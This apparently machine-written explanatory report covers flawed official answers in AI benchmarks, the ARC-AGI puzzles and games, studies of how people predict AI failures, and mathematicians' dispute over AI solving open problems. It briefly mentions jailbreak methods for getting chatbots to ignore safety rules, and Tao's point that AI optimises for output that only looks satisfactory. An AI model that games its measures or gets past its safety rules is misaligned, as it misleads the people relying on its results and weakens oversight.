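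One of the faulty questions concerns speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a second model draft text for it to accept or reject. The question was how often the main model should accept a draft if both models are the same. The official answer was less than 100%, because different hardware routines round numbers differently, but in theory the answer is exactly 100%. Another faulty question, about medicine, gave the wrong brainstem location for the cause of a complete paralysis of one of the nerves that move the eye.

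In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions that required several steps of reasoning and found that 16 of the official answers were incorrect or physically impossible. They also dropped some questions that had more than one defensible answer. One, on metal fatigue, required the solver to assume a maximum number of loading cycles. The official answer assumed ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, and a model that chose it would be marked wrong despite reasoning correctly.

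### Why the screening rule collects mistakes

Careless contributors are only part of the explanation. If the official answer is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly is marked wrong, and the question goes forward. The question is rejected only if a model gives the same wrong answer.

Suppose that 5% of drafts have a wrong official answer. The models "fail" 97% of these, and they fail 20% of the sound drafts.

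| Per 1,000 drafts | Wrong official answer | Right official answer |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts entered | 50 | 950 |
| Share that the models fail | 97% | 20% |
| Questions that survive | 48.5 | 190 |

Of the 238.5 surviving questions, 48.5 have a wrong official answer, or about 20%. The screening has quadrupled the error rate. In general, if *w* is the share of drafts with a wrong answer, and the models fail a share *a* of those and a share *b* of the sound ones, the share of wrong answers among the survivors is

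*wa* / [*wa* + (1 − *w*)*b*].

Better models make the problem worse. If they answered only 5% of the sound drafts incorrectly, 47.5 of those would survive, and slightly more than half of the surviving questions would have a wrong official answer, even though the contributors were no more careless than before.

Expert review can remove some of these mistakes, but only if the reviewers are good at finding them. A reviewer who catches 40% of wrong answers and mistakenly flags 10% of correct ones, like the checker in the first section, would reduce the share of wrong answers from 20% to about 15%. Reviewers who spend only a few minutes on a question that took a specialist days to write may do no better.

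Zhai and colleagues' results suggest that this happened in the real exam. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 correctly answered 14% of the questions with faulty wording or answers in their original form and 52% after they were repaired, compared with 43% of the whole corrected exam. All seven models with published results show the same pattern. The repaired questions were easier than the others, as one would expect if many had entered the exam only because correct answers were marked wrong. The size of the gain is less certain because models helped flag suspect questions and propose repairs, which may have swayed the experts towards the models' answers.

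Wrong official answers also limit how high scores can go. In the original exam, the best result on the faulty questions was 20%. If a quarter of the exam is faulty, a perfect solver that also scored 20% on that quarter would score about 80% overall. Part of the gap between today's models and full marks therefore comes from errors in the exam. This may help explain why Anthropic's scores with tools have barely moved, from 64.7% for Mythos Preview to 65.0% for Fable 5.1.

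A good safeguard is to have someone else solve each question without seeing the official answer. This is easier to arrange when almost anyone can solve the question than when only a handful of specialists can.

### Puzzles that are easy for people

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. ARC Prize, the organisation Chollet co-founded to run the tests, defines it as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

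In versions 1 and 2 of ARC-AGI, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, each with an input and an output. The same rule turns every input into its output, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) describes grids of up to 30 by 30 cells with ten possible colours, and a different rule for each puzzle so that memorising old puzzles does not help.

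One public puzzle from version 1 shows green outlines on a black background. In the outputs, the black areas enclosed by green cells turn yellow, but areas with a gap in the outline stay black. A person usually sees this rule within seconds. To earn the point, the solver must then colour every cell of the new grid correctly.

Not everyone solves every puzzle described as "easy for people". *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes H-ARC, a large study of all 400 puzzles in version 1's public evaluation set, in which people got about 64% right on average. For version 2, the designers tested members of the public in person and kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts. This also protects against wrong official answers, because both people would have had to make the same mistake as the designer.

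AI models scored poorly on Version 1 for about five years. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet as reporting that OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% when allowed a very large amount of computation.

ARC Prize announced version 2 three months later, on 24 March 2025, when AI systems scored in the single digits. By February 2026, Google was reporting 84.6% for its Gemini 3 Deep Think model. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, published the following month, still put language models below 20%.

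### From grids to games

For version 3, the designers replaced the grids with simple video games. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), this was the first major change of format since 2019 and was meant to test exploration, planning, memory and the ability to work out a goal. The player gets no instructions. In one game, the player has to get through a maze with guards and moving patrols, learning by trial and error what the objects do and what counts as winning. The blogger ddxgz counts 135 games, some public and the rest withheld so that AI companies cannot train on them.

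Before the launch, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. People were able to solve every game. The organisers set the human baseline for each level at the number of actions the median successful player needed. An AI system's score depends on whether it finishes and how its number of actions compares with that baseline, so a program that finds the solution by chance after thousands of actions gets a low score.

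ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, and The Decoder reported that every frontier model scored below 1%. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) called it the only test of general agentic intelligence, the ability to pursue goals in unfamiliar settings, on which AI did not yet score close to the maximum. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7, both new that spring.

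By early September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both that result and a score of 62.7%, and the difference comes from the harness. The lower score is from the standard harness, where the model can carry forward only the notes it writes down. The higher score is from a harness that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories.

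ARC Prize thinks a true AGI should manage with the standard harness, which treats every company's models alike. But human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the higher score, achieved with better memory, seems the fairer comparison with people. With that memory, GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline was demanding because it excluded players who failed to finish the level.

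Before the launch, ARC Prize hypothesized that AI might eventually finish the games but would need many more actions than people to learn how they worked. Instead, once a leading model understood a game, it generally played about as efficiently as a person. The designers correctly predicted that the models of March 2026 would fail, but they were wrong about which part of the task would stay difficult.

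### How long the tests stayed hard

| Test | Released | Early scores | Later scores | How long it stayed hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 0% (2020) | 87.5% (December 2024) | About five years |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 3.3–9.4% | 60.9%, or 65.0% with tools (September 2026) | Still well short of full marks after 20 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Single digits | 84.6% (February 2026) | 11 months |
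| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Below 1% | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness (by early September 2026) | Less than six months |

One can read this record as evidence that people can still find problems AI cannot solve. Each time AI mastered a version of ARC-AGI, people found another kind of task that untrained players could do and the best models could not. Version 3 came out only a month after a model scored 84.6% on version 2, and scores dropped almost to zero.

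But AI now beats the tests in less time than people take to write them. The designers of ARC-AGI-2 began work in late 2021 and spent more than three years on it, and AI came close to mastering it in 11 months. *ARC Prize 2025* mentions six months of focused work on version 3 while it was still unfinished, and the finished test lasted no longer than that. Scores in mathematics have also risen quickly. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a problem set from the research organisation Epoch AI, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026. Within months, Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on a revised version of that tier, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

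Some of this speed may come from companies training their models for the tests. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that even carefully made puzzles lose their value when training data targets them directly. A high score can then mean that AI has learned a type of puzzle without gaining the broader ability the puzzle was supposed to measure. The withheld games in version 3 make this less likely, but companies can still use the public ones to see what to train for.

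People are still finding tasks that AI does badly. In November 2026, *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a test of professional work in fields such as chip design, law and biology. The best model scored 12%. These tasks are not easy for people either, so we can't infer much from this result about whether ordinary people can still do things that AI cannot.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) wrote 544 prompts that people find simple and that it would be surprising for a frontier model to fail. In one, the model has to say how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across four closely related prompts.

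That drop is less serious than it sounds, because a system that is right 97% of the time and makes its mistakes at random will get four in a row right only about 89% of the time. Across all the models tested, 73% of the remaining errors involved interpreting images. The researchers mainly found a small risk of error on tasks that the models can usually do. That risk matters to anyone who relies on the models thousands of times a day, but it is very different from the near-total failure that earlier tests exposed.

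The evidence suggests that, on short puzzles anyone can solve, AI is closing the gaps faster than people can write tests. ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself. These would be harder to mark than its earlier puzzles, because nobody can write down the right answer to an open-ended problem in advance.

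## Users and consultants predicting where AI will fail

Exam writers could try each question on the models and discard any that a model got right, but people who use AI at work usually decide whether to trust a model with a task before they know how it will do. They base the decision on what they have seen the model do before and on their own sense of which tasks are hard.

### Judging a model by one answer

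Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise from one AI answer to another. They describe this with a *human generalization function*, which takes a question and the answer a person has seen a model give, and returns that person's belief that the same model will answer another question correctly. For example, someone who sees a model solve a university physics problem may expect it to manage school mathematics, but not change their opinion of its knowledge of Japanese literature.

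The researchers measured this with an online survey. Respondents estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey did not name the model. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, on subjects ranging from law to logic. In a pilot with random pairs of questions, most people did not change their estimates. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and mostly used those. They collected 18,972 examples.

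In one pair, Llama-2 70B correctly answered an economics question about how much of any extra income people spend. Respondents who saw this became more confident that it could also work out

(−8 × 1 × −1 + −5) + (−2 − −3 + 1 × −7).

The correct answer is −3, and the model got it wrong. The respondents' inference would have been sensible if a person had answered the economics question.

Such inferences can leave a user worse off with a more capable model. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic. A second can also do multivariable calculus, but fails at single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who has seen the second model solve multivariable problems gives it all three kinds of question, but gives the first model only arithmetic. With 100 questions of each kind, the first model gets 100 right and none wrong, while the second gets 200 right and 100 wrong. The user is worse off with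 the second model if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good.

Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight models. They scored how well people's beliefs would match each model's actual answers, using the formula

*yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*),

where *y* is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, *b* is the person's belief that it will be right, and *α* is the weight given to wrong answers. They then rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. Setting *α* to 1 represents a user who relies on a model whenever it seems more likely to be right than wrong, and setting it to 99 represents one who wants to be 99% sure. GPT-4 had the best score of the eight for the first user, at 0.569, and the worst for the second, at 0.379. The best score for the cautious user was 0.392, and it went to Alpaca, a much smaller and weaker model.

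The gap between 0.379 and 0.392 is small and may be due to chance. The beliefs were also BERT's estimates, based on the survey, of what people would think, and no respondent chose tasks for GPT-4. The scores are better evidence that people would misjudge all the models. When *α* is 99, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong, so these figures mean that people would have given either model a little over a 60% chance of being right on those questions. All eight models are now long out of date.

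### Treating what is hard for people as hard for AI

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested whether people make such misjudgements because they expect AI to struggle with the same things they do. They gave ChatGPT 3.5 a set of 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average adult in their sample, but it failed about a fifth of both the problems people found easy and the ones they found hard.

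The researchers then paid 911 people to predict ChatGPT's success on particular problems. The average prediction was 80%, which was almost exactly right. However, people predicted around 90% on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, when ChatGPT's success rate did not actually fall as problems got harder. They knew roughly how often the model would fail but had little idea which problems it would fail on, which is what someone needs to know when deciding which answers to check.

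People also read too much into single results. Their confidence in ChatGPT rose more when they learned it had solved a hard problem than an easy one, and fell more when it had failed on an easy problem than a hard one. Dreyfuss and Raux found a similar reaction among parents who saw real conversations with Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, but in every conversation the parents saw, it had misunderstood the question and given a useless answer. Some of the misunderstandings were ones a person might make, such as answering a question about which car seat to buy with advice on where to install it, while others were odder. Of the parents who saw the more understandable mistakes, 49% then asked for a link to the chatbot instead of a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the odder ones.

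A more recent experiment did not find this effect on people's choices. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. The tool got one, three or five wrong, with the errors on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. Those who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid about a cent less than those who had seen errors on hard ones, a difference that chance could explain.

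Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept strange errors if the pattern is easy to learn. That could reconcile the two results, because the Anthis participants saw ten attempts arranged roughly by difficulty, while Dreyfuss and Raux's participants revised their predictions after a single attempt. Bids in the Anthis study also varied only weakly with the number of errors, averaging 27 cents after one error and 21 cents after five. A bidder who expected the same success rate to continue would have bid 45 cents and 25 cents, although participants had to write their own instructions to the tool and may have doubted those too.

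### The consultants' experiment

None of these people were doing their own jobs. In the best-known test on professionals, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The "jagged frontier" is the boundary of what AI can do. It is jagged because AI may be able to do only one of two tasks that seem equally hard to a person.

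The researchers assigned 385 of the consultants to 18 tasks that GPT-4 could do well, all part of developing and marketing a new shoe. Consultants with access to GPT-4 completed about 12% more tasks than those without it and worked about 25% faster, and graders rated their answers more than 30% higher.

The other 373 consultants had an hour to advise the head of a fictional clothing company on which of its three brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet seemed complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the conclusion. GPT-4 tended to reach the wrong conclusion even when given both sources. A third of the consultants worked without AI, a third had GPT-4, and a third had GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to prompt it.

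| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompt training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time taken | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the recommendation, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Consultants with AI finished sooner than those without it but were wrong more often. The training seems to have made errors more likely, though the difference between the two AI groups is weak evidence (*p* = 0.08). Graders who did not know which brand was right scored the recommendations for coherence. They gave higher marks to those written with AI, even among those that chose the wrong brand, so a manager reading the memos would have had less warning of a mistake.

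The researchers did not record whether the consultants expected GPT-4 to handle the task, so the experiment did not test whether professionals can tell where AI will fail, although it is often taken to show that they can't. Nearly all the consultants who had GPT-4 used it at least once, and some may have doubted it at first but then found its answer convincing. The results therefore don't separate mistakes in choosing when to use GPT-4 from mistakes in judging its answers. The experiment also included only one task beyond GPT-4's abilities, which the researchers had designed to mislead, so it cannot show how often consultants meet such tasks in their normal work.

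The researchers who designed the task did predict a failure, but they needed several rounds of testing on GPT-4 to find one. Ethan Mollick, one of them, writes in One Useful Thing's *Centaurs and Cyborgs* that this "wasn't easy", but they eventually exploited the model's blind spots to get a wrong but convincing answer.

It is unclear whether current models still fail the task. The consultants used the April 2023 version of GPT-4, and the version of the study published in 2026 reports no test of a newer model. It warns that any task beyond AI's abilities may come within them when a new model is released. After three years of rapid progress, some models can probably solve this one, so the result is best read as evidence about how people behave when a model is wrong.

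### Forecasts in more recent studies

People's sense of difficulty predicts AI errors better in some fields than it did for ChatGPT 3.5 in school mathematics. *SciPredict* (2026) asked models to predict the outcomes of experiments in the natural sciences. The models were more accurate on questions that human experts rated as easier and more feasible to predict, while the models' own ratings were a poor guide to their accuracy. Image recognition is a mixed case. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) notes that poor light, blur and distance cause trouble for both AI and people, and cites earlier studies in which people could often predict which images AI would mislabel. But some AI errors baffle human observers. It is therefore a reasonable first guess that AI will struggle with what people find difficult, but users often cannot know in advance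 where that guess will be wrong.

When GPT-4 explained its answers, people became much more confident that they could predict its behavior but barely more accurate. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. They were right 61% of the time without its explanations and 63% with them, when guessing yes or no at random would give about 50%. With the explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

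Asking the model whether it will succeed is not much better. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) had models from three companies estimate their chances on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most could partly distinguish the tasks they would solve from those they would not. The models ran without extended reasoning because it could have let them solve a task before giving their estimate.

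People may be better at forecasting the field's progress than a particular model's next answer. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), people judged whether 100 AI-related research advances would happen, using the same evidence as GPT-4o. They were right on 73% of the yes-or-no questions, while GPT-4o was right on 52.5%. GPT-4o was an old model by then. Many of the advances had also already happened when the researchers recruited the participants, so they told people to skip any they recognised.

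### Whether users learn with practice

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested whether people learn where an AI fails by using it. The conditions were favourable, because the 240 participants were told after every question whether the AI had been right. The AI was a simulation with a fixed accuracy on each of three tasks: 30% at finding grammar errors, 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about pictures. Participants did ten questions of each kind, choosing each time whether to answer themselves or let the AI do it.

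Participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy moved in the right direction, but about half as fast as they should have under probability theory, given how firmly each person held their starting view. Participants also carried some of their opinion of the AI from one task to the next. For every 10 points of extra confidence at the end of one task, they started the next with 3 or 4 points more. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) had already found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they are not.

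Biswas and colleagues seem too strict in treating this carry-over as a departure from rational behaviour. People can reasonably expect a system that does well at one task to do well at others until they see evidence against it. That expectation was misleading in this experiment because the researchers had set the three accuracies independently. It would also mislead users of real systems to the extent that those systems' abilities are uneven across tasks.

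Dreyfuss and Raux gave participants more practice, with 60 mathematics problems. For each problem, the participant chose a person or the AI to solve it, then learned whether that choice had succeeded. The AI had a success rate of 66% on both the easier and harder halves of the problems, while people had a rate of 78% on the easier half and 23% on the harder half. The best plan was therefore to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. At the end, each participant assigned ten more problems of each type.

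When the researchers named the AI Morgan and presented it as humanlike, 55% of participants chose the best plan and 34% gave everything to the AI. When they presented the same AI as a "black box", 73% chose the best plan and 15% gave it everything. Practice was therefore enough for most people to choose the best plan, especially when nothing encouraged them to think of the AI as a person. However, each group had fewer than 60 participants. In an earlier, larger sample, the black box presentation also reduced the share who gave the AI everything, but it did not increase the share who chose the best plan. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of those participants had misjudged which problems were harder for people.

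The mistake also did little harm. Giving everything to the AI would produce an average of 13.2 right answers out of 20, compared with 14.4 under the best plan and 10.1 without the AI. The balance between using the AI too much and too little could be very different in work where wrong answers do serious damage.

Both experiments gave people prompt, reliable feedback on whether the AI was right, which they often lack at work. Without that feedback, even frequent users may learn little. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes a study in which people did better with ChatGPT but overestimated how well they had done. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says that AI literacy is "not really helping people" to work well with these systems.

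Mollick advises users to test AI instead of predicting where it will fail. In a passage quoted by Willison, he suggests keeping an "impossibility list" of tasks that AI can almost do, and trying them again whenever a new model comes out. This gives users the same advantage that exam writers have, but only for tasks they can mark themselves. A consultant who had put the clothing-brand problem on such a list could not have judged a new model's confident recommendation without already knowing which brand was right.

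## The Fields medallists' dispute over which problems are worth solving

While exam writers and office workers look for problems that AI will get wrong, many research mathematicians worry that AI is solving the problems they most wanted to solve themselves. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, declared that AI companies were harming the subject by using its open problems as a benchmark. Terence Tao, one of the 25, gives the full text in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). The declaration had more than 7,200 signatures within five days. Earlier the same week, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, according to *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026).

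### What the medallists object to

The medallists write that language models can now solve major open problems in many fields of mathematics. Their complaint is that AI can produce a solution without the understanding that used to come with it. For generations, anyone who solved a famous problem almost certainly had a new idea. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying that idea until students could learn it from a textbook, and a few such ideas became tools that everyone uses. Solving problems was therefore, in the declaration's terms, a "proxy" for understanding.

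The medallists expect several kinds of harm. Companies rush to announce solutions before anyone has written them up properly, isolated the new method or credited earlier work. AI's ideas will never become a living part of mathematics unless mathematicians are willing to develop them and connect them to the rest of the subject. Years of training have taught people to ask new questions as well as answer old ones, and that benefit could disappear if AI supplies the answers directly. The declaration also warns that mass-producing true-or-false statements could "destroy fertile ground".

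A few days earlier, Tao had described how that might happen, in a passage that Willison quotes. Good open problems are in limited supply, and AI is mining them in a "non-renewable fashion". Even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can set off a huge AI effort to solve it before the original project has time to develop. Mathematicians then have a reason to keep promising directions to themselves. If they do, everyone will know less about what others consider worthwhile when choosing problems.

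### Tao's argument about proxies

Tao had already made a fuller case in August, in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026). He asks readers to assume that AI will soon do a reasonable share of research-level mathematics, then asks what mathematicians want from research. His partial list of goals includes solving problems, building theories, understanding the world, training the next generation and creating work of lasting beauty.

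In the past, progress towards one of these goals usually meant progress towards the others. Someone would invent a technique to solve a hard problem, a community would form around the technique, students would learn it, and applications would follow. Mathematicians could therefore reward people for solving problems and trust that the rest would come too.

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Tao gives two reasons to expect AI to have this effect on mathematics. Generative AI optimises for output that looks satisfactory, which makes it unusually good at finding gaps between a measure and what it is supposed to measure. AI companies also have a financial incentive to pursue achievements that are easy to advertise, such as solving problems.

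Tao shows the difficulty by trying to write down what mathematicians want from problem-solving. If the goal is only to solve as many problems as possible, people will produce many wrong proofs, so he adds verification. But a verified proof may be one that nobody understands, so it also needs a clear explanation. Even a well-explained proof does little for a field until other mathematicians digest and accept it. Finally, in what Tao calls canonicalisation, mathematicians restate the result in its natural generality, find the right proof to replace the first one, and teach it as part of the standard theory.

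AI and proof checkers speed up the first two of these five stages the most. Tao thinks AI can help least with canonicalisation, because it requires slow agreement among many people. He therefore expects "proof abundance", in which proofs pile up faster than people can check, explain, referee or absorb them. Two months later, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems.

He also argues that an explanation can be too polished. A human author tends to leave signs of difficulty, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, that show readers where to slow down. An AI-written proof may present the routine and difficult steps as equally easy. In June, the First Proof referees found that many AI solutions did worse, explaining the easy steps at length and skimming the hard ones.

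Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to a proof and more for explaining, refereeing and organising results. He suggests that nobody should publish a result unless its human authors can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. By this standard, a proof that no person can explain is incomplete even if a program has verified every step.

Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, points out in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that this argument applies to mathematicians' own institutions as much as to AI companies. Universities count papers, and journals compete for results, so he finds it strange to blame machines for becoming very efficient at producing what the profession rewards. He thinks the medallists missed a chance to demand that those rewards change. Tao does call for such a change in his essay,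 but the declaration says only that the profession will need to adapt in several ways.

### Nguyen's and Gowers's replies

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding. In the other response on Proofs and Prompts, he argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. Mathematicians once relied on geometric constructions, then on symbolic calculation, and later on numerical algorithms and computer-assisted proofs. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry, runs to thousands of pages, more than any individual can fully absorb. Mathematicians also routinely use theorems whose proofs they have not digested. In Nguyen's view, building on a machine's verified proof extends this practice, and a large number of such proofs could usefully force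 people to decide what is worth understanding.

The classification makes this a serious objection. If mathematicians accept a proof that no single person has mastered, they cannot reject an AI proof just because it is too large for one person to master. Tao's rule could still separate the two cases if experts can each explain part of the classification but nobody can explain any part of the AI proof.

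Nguyen's comparison with navigation is less persuasive. Finding longitude at sea was once a great scientific challenge, and nobody regrets that satellites now do it. But sailors wanted to know where they were and did not need to understand how their position was found, whereas the medallists deny that mathematicians mainly want answers.

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who did not sign the letter, disagrees with them on that point. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), he does agree that mathematics is in crisis and that people can learn a great deal from a problem they fail to solve. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that two positive cubes never add up to another cube, and likewise for all higher powers. He started with the differences between successive cubes. For 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125, these are 7, 19, 37 and 61. The differences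 between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the differences between those are 6 and 6. He noticed that repeatedly taking differences of *n*th powers always leads to a constant, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. This did not prove the theorem, but it helped him understand difference sequences when he met them again in his education.

Gowers's main reason for not signing was that the declaration treats solving problems as only a means to understanding. He describes a spectrum of mathematicians, from those who want understanding and value problems because they lead to it, to those who want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps. He thinks mathematics has benefited from having both, and does not want to tell a large share of mathematicians, himself included, that their temperament is wrong.

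If Gowers is right, no single goal can settle which problems are worth solving, but that does not lessen the medallists' worry. When AI solves a problem first, people who do mathematics for the pleasure of solving problems may lose more than people who mainly want to understand the answer.

Other replies accept the loss but argue that it is worth bearing. The economist Tyler Cowen expects fewer economists to carry the ideas of their subject in their heads if AI can give them the right answer. He finds this disturbing, but in *The mathematicians rebel against AI* (2026) he predicts enormous benefits to economic science that economists cannot yet foresee. András Juhász of Oxford, in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), wants to protect people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but would not keep problems unsolved just to preserve a familiar way of working.

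### Choosing well and having the right to choose

Evidence can show whether people choose problems better than AI does. Whether people should keep making that choice, however good AI becomes, is a separate question.

In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, the Princeton computer scientist Mark Braverman (2026) defends people's right to choose which problems are worth solving. He argues that AI can help people explore and evaluate questions but cannot decide what matters to them. Critics accuse mathematicians of moving the goalposts whenever AI reaches them. Braverman replies that moving them is part of a mathematician's job. If somebody discovered how to make gold, nobody would object to appraisers immediately lowering its price, and mathematicians may likewise value proofs less once they are easy to produce. He writes that people are the reference point for these judgements and "not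 a runner being chased".

The mathematician Daniel Litt argues that the case for human mathematicians does not depend on their choosing better problems than AI. In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) imagines a machine that has a good sense of what people find interesting, answers many of their most pressing questions and asks many more fundamental ones. He thinks mathematicians would still be necessary, because the machine's answers would not by themselves produce human understanding. He also advises against rewarding people for skills such as asking questions merely because AI is currently weaker at them, since universities change much more slowly than models.

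Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, want the profession to put more weight on judgement and vision. They propose that departments consider talks, discussion and oral examination as well as papers when hiring. This would help keep people capable of making the choices that Braverman assigns to them. The plan would be riskier if it relied on people choosing better than AI.

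Braverman's argument works best for pure mathematics, where most theorems have no direct use and matter because people value them. In other fields, people may have the right to choose a line of research and still choose one that fails, and they would then want to know whether AI could have warned them.

### Predicting which research will work

The First Proof organisers say they know of no experiment that would measure whether AI can make good conjectures. People judge a conjecture over years, by what they learn from working on it, whereas a proof is right or wrong as soon as it is written. Researchers have therefore tested related skills, mostly in AI research, where experiments are quick. Some of these tests compare the AI's judgement with how the research turned out, and others compare it with what researchers preferred.

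In an early test, Luo and colleagues had language models rewrite the results in the abstracts of published neuroscience papers, leaving the background and methods unchanged. Models and human experts then had to pick the original from each pair, and the models did better. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) consider this task easy, because even a small model, Llama-2-7B, was right more than 80% of the time after some extra training. The task is also quite different from choosing what to research, since other scientists had already decided which experiments to run and journals had decided which to publish.

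Wen and colleagues set a harder task. They took pairs of competing methods from AI conference papers, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety rules, removed the results, and asked which method had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs, gave it a tool for searching earlier papers, and tested it on 1,585 newer pairs. It was right on 77% of them.

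For the comparison with people, 25 researchers in language processing judged 45 pairs in their own specialities. Five researchers judged each pair, taking about nine minutes each, and their majority view counted as the human answer.

| | Right answers on the 45 pairs |
|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic, picked afterwards | 60.0% |
| Trained GPT-4.1 with paper search | 64.4% |

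The experts did no better than guessing. The model got seven more pairs right than they did, and only two more than the hand-picked best experts, so its lead is less certain than it looks from the percentages.

Models without the special training scored little better than 50% on the full test. Random guessing would score only 25%, because Wen and colleagues asked about each pair twice, in both orders, and counted an inconsistent answer as wrong. Even so, the training clearly made a large difference. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) similarly reports that small models trained on such comparisons beat frontier models without that training.

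A prediction of this kind can save a laboratory from running the weaker of two experiments, but it doesn't show whether either benchmark was worth improving. The test pairs also come from published papers, so they leave out ideas that failed so badly that nobody wrote about them.

### Ideas before and after someone tries them

Si and colleagues had an AI agent and human experts propose new ways of prompting language models. According to *IdeaTaste*, reviewers at first rated the AI ideas higher, but the advantage narrowed after researchers carried the ideas out. The reviewers had apparently overrated the AI ideas when judging the written proposals.

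Outcomes like these take a lot of work to collect. Wen and colleagues, who reused 35 of the ideas, report that researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each, or about 3,600 hours in all. Their trained model correctly predicted whether the new idea would beat an existing method in 21 of the 33 cases that were not ties. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is only modest evidence that the model can evaluate unpublished ideas. All the ideas also concerned prompting, a topic someone had chosen beforehand.

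The newest evidence favours AI more strongly, but only after somebody has chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, but tests only the last two. Jaffe and Sherburn created eight tasks typical of AI research, such as selecting training data for a language model. In each attempt, a model or human expert proposed experiments one at a time and learned the results. The same AI programmer carried out everyone's experiments, so programming skill did not affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one specialised chip.

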